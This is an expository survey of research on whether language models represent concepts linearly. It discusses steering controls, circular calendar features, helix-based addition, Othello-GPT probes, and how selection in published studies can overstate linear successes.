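- Add random vectors of equal length at the same layer and position. If they have a similar effect, the cause is disruption and not the concept. This control is easy to pass, though. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors are so close to orthogonal to g that a vector with a cosine of only 0.1 would typically have about six times their effect.
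- Make a vector by the same recipe after randomly swapping which text in each pair counts as positive. This reveals effects of the prompt format, such as a push toward the letter B. Vectors for unrelated concepts, scaled to the same length, provide a similar check.
- Measure how far steered states lie from natural ones, and check whether the effect appears at strengths that keep them close.
- Transplant a natural value. Take a positive and a negative review, and replace only the part of one hidden state that lies along v with the corresponding part of the other. If the model then treats the review as having the opposite sentiment, v carries information that the model uses at a strength that occurs naturally.
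- Remove the variation along v. If the model still distinguishes positive from negative reviews as well as before, it doesn't depend on v for that task.

When steering fails, the first thing to check is whether the vector was estimated well. Braun found that vectors made from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely, while about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets. More data reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias shared by all the examples, as when the positive reviews are also longer. Training a vector directly, as ReFT-r1 does, can show whether some other vector at the same layer works on new inputs. If one does, the original failure is only weak evidence against linearity. The case against a single direction is much stronger if well-estimated and trained vectors both fail across layers and strengths, while a curved or input-dependent intervention succeeds.

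## What do circular and other multidimensional features refute?

Several language models place the days of the week in a circle, and no single direction can represent a circle. This result, which critics of the linear representation hypothesis often cite, may contradict only part of the hypothesis, because a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace just as a line is. The hypothesis has usually combined the claim that every feature lies along a line with the claim that each hidden state is a sum of a few features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate these claims and dispute only the first.

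### Features that need more than one dimension

Two numbers that describe a point in a plane may represent two separate features, such as a city's latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multidimensional feature reducible if shifting and rotating its coordinates can split it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. A feature is also reducible if the split gives a mixture, in which one part is zero for some inputs. For example, if each breed of dog has its own direction, the values for other breeds are zero in a text about poodles. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

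Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 are irreducible. Their two coordinates are dependent, because the vertical coordinate must be 0 if the horizontal one is 1, but must be 1 or −1 if the horizontal one is 0. They remain dependent however the circle is rotated. The circle is also not a mixture, because no straight line passes through more than two of its points. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each kind of split.

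"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few vectors in a large dictionary. Training penalises an autoencoder for every dictionary vector it uses. If the dictionary had only two vectors for the plane of a circle, almost every point would need both. Learning many vectors that point to different parts of the circle reduces the penalty, because each point then needs only one. Neighbouring vectors have high cosine similarity, so a circle should appear as a cluster in the dictionary.

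Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors into clusters, rebuilt hidden states from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found days and months. On a combined score for irreducibility, the three GPT-2 clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. Few other high-scoring clusters had an obvious meaning. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses most of them.

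### What a circle rules out

Suppose that the days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1, one every 51.4 degrees:

| Day | Position | Offset to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0.00, −0.87) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
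| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

The seven offsets have the same length, but each points in a different direction, and they sum to zero apart from rounding. Averaging offsets, which helped in word2vec, would therefore give zero here. The mean cosine between two different offsets is −1/6, lower than the mean for any of the four relation types in BATS.

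The offsets from each day to the next sum to zero wherever the seven points lie, because seven steps from Monday lead back to Monday. A relation that leads back to its starting point, as antonymy also does, can't have a constant nonzero offset, so finding that the days form a circle adds no further evidence against a constant offset.

On the circle, a single matrix could replace the offset. The rotation that turns (x, y) into (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y) moves each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. Applying it twice moves each day two days ahead. If the circle is centred on a point c instead of the origin, the map from a day's vector h to the next day's is Rh + (c − Rc), where R is the rotation matrix. This map multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, as do the linear relational embeddings of Hernandez and colleagues.

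Linear probes can also identify individual days on the circle. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. In this sense every day has its own direction, but no single direction gives the day of the week. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same value along Monday's direction.

Whether the circle refutes the strong form of the hypothesis depends on how one counts features. If "day of the week" is a single feature and every feature must be one direction, the circle is a counterexample, and Lee and colleagues list it as one. It does not refute the weak form, which requires only some features to be directions.

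It also fits a revised hypothesis that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, adapt from Engels and colleagues. Each feature has a subspace, and a hidden state is the sum of one vector from the subspace of each feature that is present. A concept direction is the special case of a one-dimensional subspace. The revised hypothesis may be too permissive, because the whole space of hidden states is itself a subspace and would fit any feature. Engels and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring that features be irreducible and that their subspaces be nearly at right angles.

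### Do models calculate with the circles?

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them calendar questions, such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 even though it has both circles, so having the circles isn't enough to do the task.

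They then trained a linear probe to map the hidden state at the day's token to the corresponding point on a circle. To change Monday into Thursday, they moved the state to Thursday's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, so that the state at that token differed between days only in its two coordinates in the plane.

In the early layers of both models, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about Thursday. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored on average 2.58 higher than the original, which makes it about 13 times as likely. With the plane that the sparse autoencoder found, the difference was 2.01. Engels and colleagues also moved the state to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

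So both models read the day from this plane, but they might not reach the answer by rotating it. Research on ordinary addition shows what calculation by rotation could look like. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number a roughly as a matrix multiplied by a list of nine values. The first value is a itself, and the others are

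cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value grows steadily, while each of the four pairs goes round a circle once every T numbers. With only one pair, the shape would be a helix, like a spiral staircase. If T were 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 would lie directly above one another.

To test this description in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's hidden state with the one the helix predicts for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real hidden state for the right number. Using the nine strongest principal components (the directions of greatest variance) raised the score by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than the principal components on some other tasks,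 such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably leaves out some of the structure in how the model represents numbers.

On a helix, adding 1 is again a matrix plus a constant vector, because it raises the steady value by 1 and turns the circle for T = 10 by 36 degrees. Adding two numbers from a prompt is harder. The angles have to be added, and

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

requires multiplying values that depend on different numbers. No linear map of the two states can do that. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J bring both helices to the last token, and feedforward networks there combine them into the helix for the sum.

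Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Like the circle, it contradicts the claim that each feature is one direction. It does not contradict the version that allows subspaces, because nine fixed vectors span the helix. The helix also includes one direction along which numbers increase, which supports the weak form.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't answer calendar questions by the same method, with a circle that repeats every seven days or twelve months. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

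Their main evidence comes from exchanging parts of hidden states between prompts. They trained a method to find the small subspace that determines the answer at each layer. When they copied the contents of this subspace at layer 18 from the problem 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for days, months and hours. Copying from a month question into an addition problem gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never produced the name of a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers, which a twelve-month circle could not have distinguished.

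Feucht and colleagues still found the calendar circles at the token for the day or month across the layers. But at the last token, where the model works out the answer, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model had already combined the two inputs at layer 18, mostly with 28 of that layer's feedforward neurons (about 0.2%). Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

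These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, because the model can use the early circle to identify which day a question mentions without using it for the addition. The 28 neurons also write to circles, but these have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks. So this model does calculate with multidimensional features, but not mainly with the best-known ones. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that count forward, so other models may work differently.

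### A code that uses magnitude

The circle and the helix each have their own subspace, but in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a code in which features do not. They trained gated recurrent networks, which keep everything they have read in a single state vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and used the length of the vector to record the symbol's position in the sequence.

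Suppose that the symbol a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), and that the network multiplies the first symbol by 1 and the second by 0.1 before adding them. The four possible sequences become:

- aa: (1.1, 0)
- ab: (1, 0.1)
- ba: (0.1, 1)
- bb: (0, 1.1)

All four points lie on one line, and the second symbol alternates between a and b along it. No linear probe can identify the points whose second symbol is a, because a single threshold can't separate alternating points. But the network can recover the sequence by identifying the first symbol from the larger entry, subtracting it, and reading the second from what remains. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

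They tested three explanations by changing a symbol in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence exactly. The first explanation assumes a separate subspace for each position, the second assumes one for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the third is the magnitude-based code.

| Entries in the state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Magnitude |
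|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks used subspaces, apparently because they had room for them. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a code with a direction for every combination needs 270 directions, while the magnitude code needs only 30. The magnitude test also succeeded in the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The case that the small networks use the magnitude code also depends on two subspace tests failing and on ordinary linear and non-linear probes being unable to decode the sequence. A probe that removed one symbol at a time decoded it with about 98% accuracy.

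This result contradicts the strong form even if features can occupy subspaces. One small network is enough to refute Lee and colleagues' version, which allows no exceptions, but not Smith's, which only has to hold for "the vast majority" of features. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes but did not test this.

This code still contains constant offsets. In the example, changing the second symbol from a to b adds (−0.1, 0.1), whatever the first symbol is. Csordás and colleagues made their changes in the same way, by adding the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position. So paired states can differ by a constant offset even when no linear probe can read the feature.

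### A continuous ring or seven points

A plot of the seven days in a circle doesn't show whether the positions between them represent anything. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and propose that its representation matches those values continuously and one to one. The representation should then be an unbroken loop if the feature is continuous time through the week, and seven separate points if the feature is only the name of the day.

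Engels and colleagues favoured the view that the representation is continuous. In Mistral, the state for a phrase such as "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly toward Monday, and "very late" shifted it toward Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) added evidence from steering. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average states for the seven answers at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and moved the state along it in small steps. Probability shifted from each day to the next in order. When they moved the state in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The average distance between the outputs and a curve fitted to the model's natural outputs was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one.

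Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, challenge both results. Earlier studies had found that models react little to small changes around naturally occurring states, and more strongly elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues therefore measured how much a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28 at many points on and around the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one centred on each day and extending inward and outward like a spoke. When they moved the state around the ring at a constant speed, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to that layer being close to the output, so that a gradual change in the state almost directly produces a gradual change in the scores.

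They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the ring. If position on the ring tracked time continuously, late Monday evening should lie almost halfway to Tuesday, around 25 degrees from Monday's centre. Clock times shifted the state in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Changes of the same length outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely in other directions.

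With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the state along one day's radius toward the centre of the ring rather than around the ring toward the other day, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either.

The last test used about 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The states for each day were widely scattered, and many fell between the days. But most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven names at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven states from each one. This reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven clusters with few states between them.

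For weekdays, this evidence outweighs the earlier case for continuity because it directly tests whether natural inputs occupy the gaps and whether positions there affect the model's predictions about time. The sensitivity results are less decisive because the scores of weekday names account for much, though not all, of the pattern, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural states. They also note that weekdays have seven separate names, so a concept like colour could behave differently.

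The heptagon argument needs only seven points, so it holds either way. But the days are somewhat less clearly irreducible if they are separate points. If the days are equally common, a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data, which makes the feature closer to a mixture than an evenly filled circle would be.

### Circles in word2vec

The calendar circles probably have the same origin as word2vec's offsets. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), by Karkada and colleagues, starts from the observation that how often two months occur together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The pointwise mutual information of March and April is therefore about the same as that of September and October. Moving every month forward by one barely changes a table of these values for all pairs of months, and the strongest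 patterns in a table with this symmetry are waves around the year.

The slowest wave comes as a cosine and a sine, each rising and falling once a year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Faster waves are weaker and bend the circle out of its plane. This could explain why the weekday and month circles in Mistral look neat in two dimensions but weave up and down in a third, as Modell and colleagues found.

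Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in word2vec-style vectors trained on Wikipedia, so word2vec is a precedent for circles as well as offsets. The month circle remained when they removed every count of two months occurring together, much as the king and queen analogy remains without sentences that contain both words. Words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the months' order.

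Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar conclusion with a network that only has to compress lists of which words occur in a passage. It arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" on December's side, because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. In a simpler test with 12 artificial features, the arrangement depended on the network's number of dimensions. The features formed a circle with fewer than 6 dimensions and pairs of opposites with 6 to 10. With 12, each feature had its own direction. Prieto and colleagues therefore attribute the circles to compression of correlated words, which requires no calculation with dates. That fits the finding that Llama-3.1-8B has calendar circles but adds in decimal numbers.

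A linear probe that reads the year from a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model stores years along a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover a position in time or space by combining several waves, and that its error shrinks as more waves become available. They confirmed this for years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia.

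## Do published successes overstate how often concepts are linear?

Suppose a language model encodes 100 relations, 30 of them linearly. Suppose also that researchers can't test all 100, and that their choices of relation, example, layer and scoring rule lead them to report 80% of the linear relations but only 20% of the others. They would then report 24 linear relations and 14 others, so 63% of the reported relations would be linear, about twice the true share.

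The odds that a relation is linear start at 30 to 70, and the filters multiply them by 80/20, or 4. This factor depends only on the ratio between the rates at which linear and non-linear cases pass, so a filter that discards half of all cases adds no bias if it treats both kinds alike. Three mild filters that each favour linear cases by 1.6 to 1 together also multiply the odds by about 4. The real rates are unknown, but the published protocols show where such filters could operate.

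### Choosing relations and facts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers draw up their own. Hernandez and colleagues took six of their 47 relations from Wikidata and 20 from an existing dataset of facts, and wrote the other 21 themselves. They acknowledge that the list leaves out numerical relations, physical relations and multi-step reasoning. They found that a linear map worked for most subjects in 48% of these relations, but a different list could give a very different figure.

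They also kept only the facts that the model answered correctly. For GPT-J, that meant 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples. The filter removed few whole relations, but it reduced some far more than others, as their ten largest relations show:

| Relation | Facts listed | Share GPT-J got right | Faithfulness of the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person → mother | 994 | 18% | 14% |
| Person → father | 991 | 21% | 7% |
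| Athlete → position | 952 | 26% | 42% |
| Landmark → continent | 947 | 84% | 56% |
| Person → native language | 919 | 78% | 65% |
| Landmark → country | 836 | 68% | 36% |
| Person → occupation | 821 | 16% | 49% |
| Company → headquarters | 674 | 47% | 21% |
| Product → company | 522 | 70% | 31% |
| Musician → instrument | 513 | 46% | 59% |

Relations that GPT-J answers more accurately tend to have more faithful linear maps, though the rank correlation is only 0.43. A similar pattern may hold within each relation if models answer frequent facts correctly more often and also represent them more linearly, as Merullo, Smith and colleagues' results suggest. Testing only the facts a model answers correctly would then favour linear cases.

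The maps agreed with GPT-J on about 45% of the factual examples that passed the filter. If they had failed on every excluded example, the overall rate would have been about 22%, so the filter could at most have doubled the measured agreement.

Other results suggest that the true effect is smaller. Rohweder and colleagues scored every listed fact, whether or not the model got it right, by checking whether the map gave the model's own answer. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness was 88% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, almost the same as in GPT-J with the filter. The models differ, so this comparison is only a rough check. Valer and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 was poor at recognising subjective sentences. A linear probe could still approximately recover its wrong answers, so a model's wrong answers can be as linear as its correct ones.

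The filter also suits Hernandez and colleagues' question of how a model retrieves a fact. If GPT-J hasn't learned what instrument someone plays, there is no retrieval for a linear map to approximate. The filter is a problem only if readers take the result as an estimate of how much of a model's computation is linear.

Todd and colleagues filtered for correct answers at three points. They extracted function vectors from prompts the model completed correctly, tested them on questions it could answer when given ten examples, and chose attention heads using only tasks on which the model was more accurate with examples than it would be by always giving the most common answer. When they removed the filter on test questions, GPT-J's results hardly changed, dropping slightly on a few tasks.

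Their choice of featured tasks made a bigger difference. They describe the six tasks in the main analysis as representative, but function vectors did about ten percentage points better on those six than on the other 34, in both GPT-J and the largest LLaMA-2 model. A reader who saw only the six would overestimate the method.

Todd and colleagues also published their weaker results, naming four tasks on which the vector did little in GPT-J: synonyms, sentiment, changing a first letter to lower case, and naming an athlete's sport. Yet Hernandez and colleagues' linear map for athletes and sports had a faithfulness of 76% in the same model. Whether this relation counts as a success depends on which linear claim a study tests, so a count of successes across studies combines results for different claims.

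### Choosing layers and settings

Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to make their edits as successful as possible. The layers ranged from the input embedding to layer 11, and the number of directions from 17 to 243. In describing how they made these choices, they don't mention using a separate set of facts. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and scaling factor for each relation, and acknowledge that they chose the best one on the same subjects they then used for scoring.

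Reporting the best of many attempts inflates a score, especially when there are few subjects. If all 36 combinations had a true success rate of 50%, rates measured on 24 subjects would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the best of 36 independent attempts would average about 72%. With 994 subjects, the best would average about 53%.

The real inflation must be smaller, because the 36 attempts share the same subjects and neighbouring layers give similar results. Tuning inflates scores more for relations with fewer examples. The dataset has 24 countries for the capitals relation, a well-known success, and 994 people for the mothers relation, a well-known failure, so tuning helps the success more. But this uneven inflation can't explain a gap as wide as 88% against 7%, and some large relations also score well.

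In their main comparison, Todd and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using one layer per model for all tasks. Settings can also hide linear structure. For example, Valer and colleagues' trained probes found relations that the Jacobian method missed.

Feucht and colleagues chose a lead-in phrase for each task, such as "You will have to pay in" before countries and currencies. Without these phrases, the analogy arithmetic was less accurate on many tasks. The drop was especially large for currencies, perhaps because a word like "real" isn't recognizable as a currency on its own. Supplying a context is reasonable because hidden states always depend on context, and Feucht and colleagues published the results both with and without the phrases. But a success with a chosen phrase supports a claim only about words in that context.

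### Scoring the answers

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the nearest neighbour only among the words in the task. Their smaller currency task has 30 countries, which gives at most 60 candidates. Picking one word from 60 takes 5.9 bits of information, while picking one from the 400,000 words in Montalvão's analysis takes 18.6. Using the short list therefore supplies about two-thirds of those 18.6 bits before any arithmetic. It also excludes wrong answers from outside the relation, like the city of Mosul, which ranked above Iraq in a word2vec analogy.

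This affects the 80% accuracy figure more than the finding behind it. Feucht and colleagues scored raw hidden states against the same list, so the improvement from filtering them through attention heads is still good evidence.

Another scoring rule checks only the first token of an answer, so a wrong answer that starts with the same token as the right one is marked correct. This rule made universities look moderately linear in OLMo-3-7B. Hernandez and colleagues had warned of this problem, and their 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues found that in six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the possible answers share a first token with another answer.

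The rule doesn't guarantee a high score, though. The names of mothers and fathers have the most first tokens in common, yet those relations are among the least faithful. The overlap is more extreme in LLaMA, which splits years into digits. All the presidents' birth years in the dataset begin with 1, so a map that always returned 1 would get a perfect score. Hernandez and colleagues left that relation out of their LLaMA results.

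Valer and colleagues propose a general check for such trivial successes. Let H be the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all options are equally likely. Their score is

1 − H(average probabilities) + average H

If the model always answers "University" with certainty, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. A probe can then match the model without using the hidden state. If the model is certain each time but its answers are spread evenly over the options, the first entropy is 1, the second is 0, and the score is 0, so high agreement between probe and model is much more informative.

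### Othello and the choice of description

Changing how a concept is described can also favour a linear result. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the board from the model's hidden states but linear probes did poorly. For a time, this looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

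Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", which raised the best accuracy of linear probes from 75% to over 99%. The 75% was not far above the 62% achieved by guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game. Non-linear probes had reached 98.7% with the original labels.

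A hidden state can linearly encode whether a piece belongs to the player about to move without linearly encoding the piece's colour. For example, let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when m and t have the same sign. If the hidden state is (m, t), black pieces lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white pieces at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The line m = 0 separates the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, but no straight line separates black from white, because each colour occupies opposite corners of a square.

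One could object that the researchers changed the question until a linear probe passed, which almost always works given enough freedom. Nanda and colleagues discuss an imaginary neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly, and they concede that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Researchers also have more reason to look for a better description when a linear probe fails than when it succeeds, so over time failures are turned into successes but rarely the reverse.

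In this case, however, there is good evidence of a discovery. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts that the idea came from neurons that fired on every other move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others, rather than from trying out labels. Nanda also reports that Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was working from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg expected the representation to be non-linear.

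The new description also passed an intervention test, which a label chosen only because a probe could read it would have no particular reason to pass. If the model uses the "mine" direction, adding it to the hidden states should change which moves the model predicts are legal. Nanda and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions. Without intervention, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to the altered board. Adding the direction at each layer reduced this to 0.10, about as good as the 0.12 from the earlier, more complicated method.

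A count of successful linear probes would include models that don't use the information the probes find. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiments on smaller models. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read a board from one-layer models, but these models didn't use that information to choose moves, while a model with four layers and one head did.

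### What the published record can show

Many papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis don't test it, so the rapid growth in their number doesn't necessarily mean that support for it is growing. Lee and colleagues sorted a selection of these papers by how they use the hypothesis. They list 11 papers with supporting examples, 6 with counterexamples, 1 that studies when the hypothesis holds and 2 that apply statistical tests. They also list 38 that assume it to justify linear methods such as probes and steering vectors, and 5 that assume it in theoretical work. Some papers appear in more than one group.

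A paper that assumes linearity can still make sound observations, but experiments that use only linear methods can't show whether a non-linear method would have worked better. Counting each such paper as support for linearity would count the same assumption many times.

The split of 11 to 6 also doesn't estimate how often concepts are linear, because researchers choose counterexamples as deliberately as successes. Weekdays, months and the periodic table have a repeating structure that is obvious without examining a model. Engels and colleagues found their calendar circles with an automated search, but those circles were among the few high-scoring clusters with an obvious meaning. Such cases can refute the claim that all concepts are linear, but they provide as little evidence about the typical concept as the capitals of countries do.

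The studies also report many failures. Hernandez and colleagues reported that their maps did badly on companies and their CEOs, and Feucht and colleagues plotted all 27 of the additional tasks they took from Todd and colleagues, including many that failed. This is evidence against the idea that researchers hide bad results. But a failure can be easier to publish alongside a success than alone, so whole studies may still have gone unpublished because of their results, which is known as publication bias.

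Direct evidence of publication bias would require comparing published studies with all the studies that researchers started. Lee and colleagues' counts include only published papers, so they can't be used for this comparison. The protocols of Hernandez, Todd, Feucht and Rohweder show selection within studies, but not selection in which studies get published.

Researchers have plausible motives to publish both linear and non-linear results. Nanda wrote that linear representations are convenient for reverse-engineering a model, and that a truly non-linear Othello-GPT would have made the project look less promising. But a counterexample to a popular hypothesis is attractive to publish, and the first Othello paper was published with its non-linear result. The size and even the direction of any publication bias are therefore uncertain.

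### Sampling concepts fairly

A fair estimate needs a claim that can fail, which is why Lee and colleagues tie each claim to one feature, model, layer and set of texts. They also define such a claim formally. Let h(x) be the hidden state at the chosen layer for an input x from the set D, and y(x) the true value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

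average over D of loss(Wh(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where the loss measures the error and ε is the largest average error allowed. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the left side is the probe's error rate. They treat the model's use of the feature as a separate claim.

At layer 4 of Othello-GPT, in games of random legal moves, the error is 1% for the feature "mine, yours or empty" and 25% for "black, white or empty". With an allowed error ε of 2%, only the first feature passes. The two results are compatible because they concern different features. But colour would also pass if ε were 30%, so researchers have to fix ε before they see the results. The specification also doesn't determine which features to test. Even many well-specified claims could mislead readers about how often concepts are linear if researchers choose the features they expect to be linear.

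A study designed to estimate how common linear concepts are could proceed as follows:

1. Draw relations at random from a large catalogue, such as the properties in Wikidata, with fixed quotas for rare and common relations and for those with few and many possible answers.
2. Fix the prompts, the linear claim and the allowed error in advance. Choose layers and other settings on one set of subjects and score them on another.
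3. Compare the map with the model's own answers on all facts, then report the correct ones separately. Relations that the model doesn't know count as untested, not as non-linear.
4. Score complete answers, and check that the model has identified the right subject. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo seemed to associate the actor Rolf Thommessen with a law firm of the same name.
5. Include a map that always gives the most common answer, a probe trained on shuffled labels and a non-linear probe. The first two expose trivial successes. The last helps to separate a non-linear representation from missing information.
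6. Allow new descriptions, as in Othello, but record every attempt and test the final one on new data and with an intervention.
7. Publish the result for every relation drawn.

If 30 of 100 relations passed, the 95% confidence interval for the share of passing relations in the catalogue would run from about 21% to 39%. The same formula would give 34% to 62% for Hernandez and colleagues' 48%, but it isn't valid there because their relations weren't a random sample.

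Even with this design, the result depends on how relations are sampled. Drawing each relation in the catalogue with equal probability describes the range of things a model can represent, but it gives obscure relations as much weight as capitals. Drawing them in proportion to how often they come up in text would instead describe what the model does on a typical page. This would probably produce a higher linear share, because linear maps tend to work better for frequent facts.
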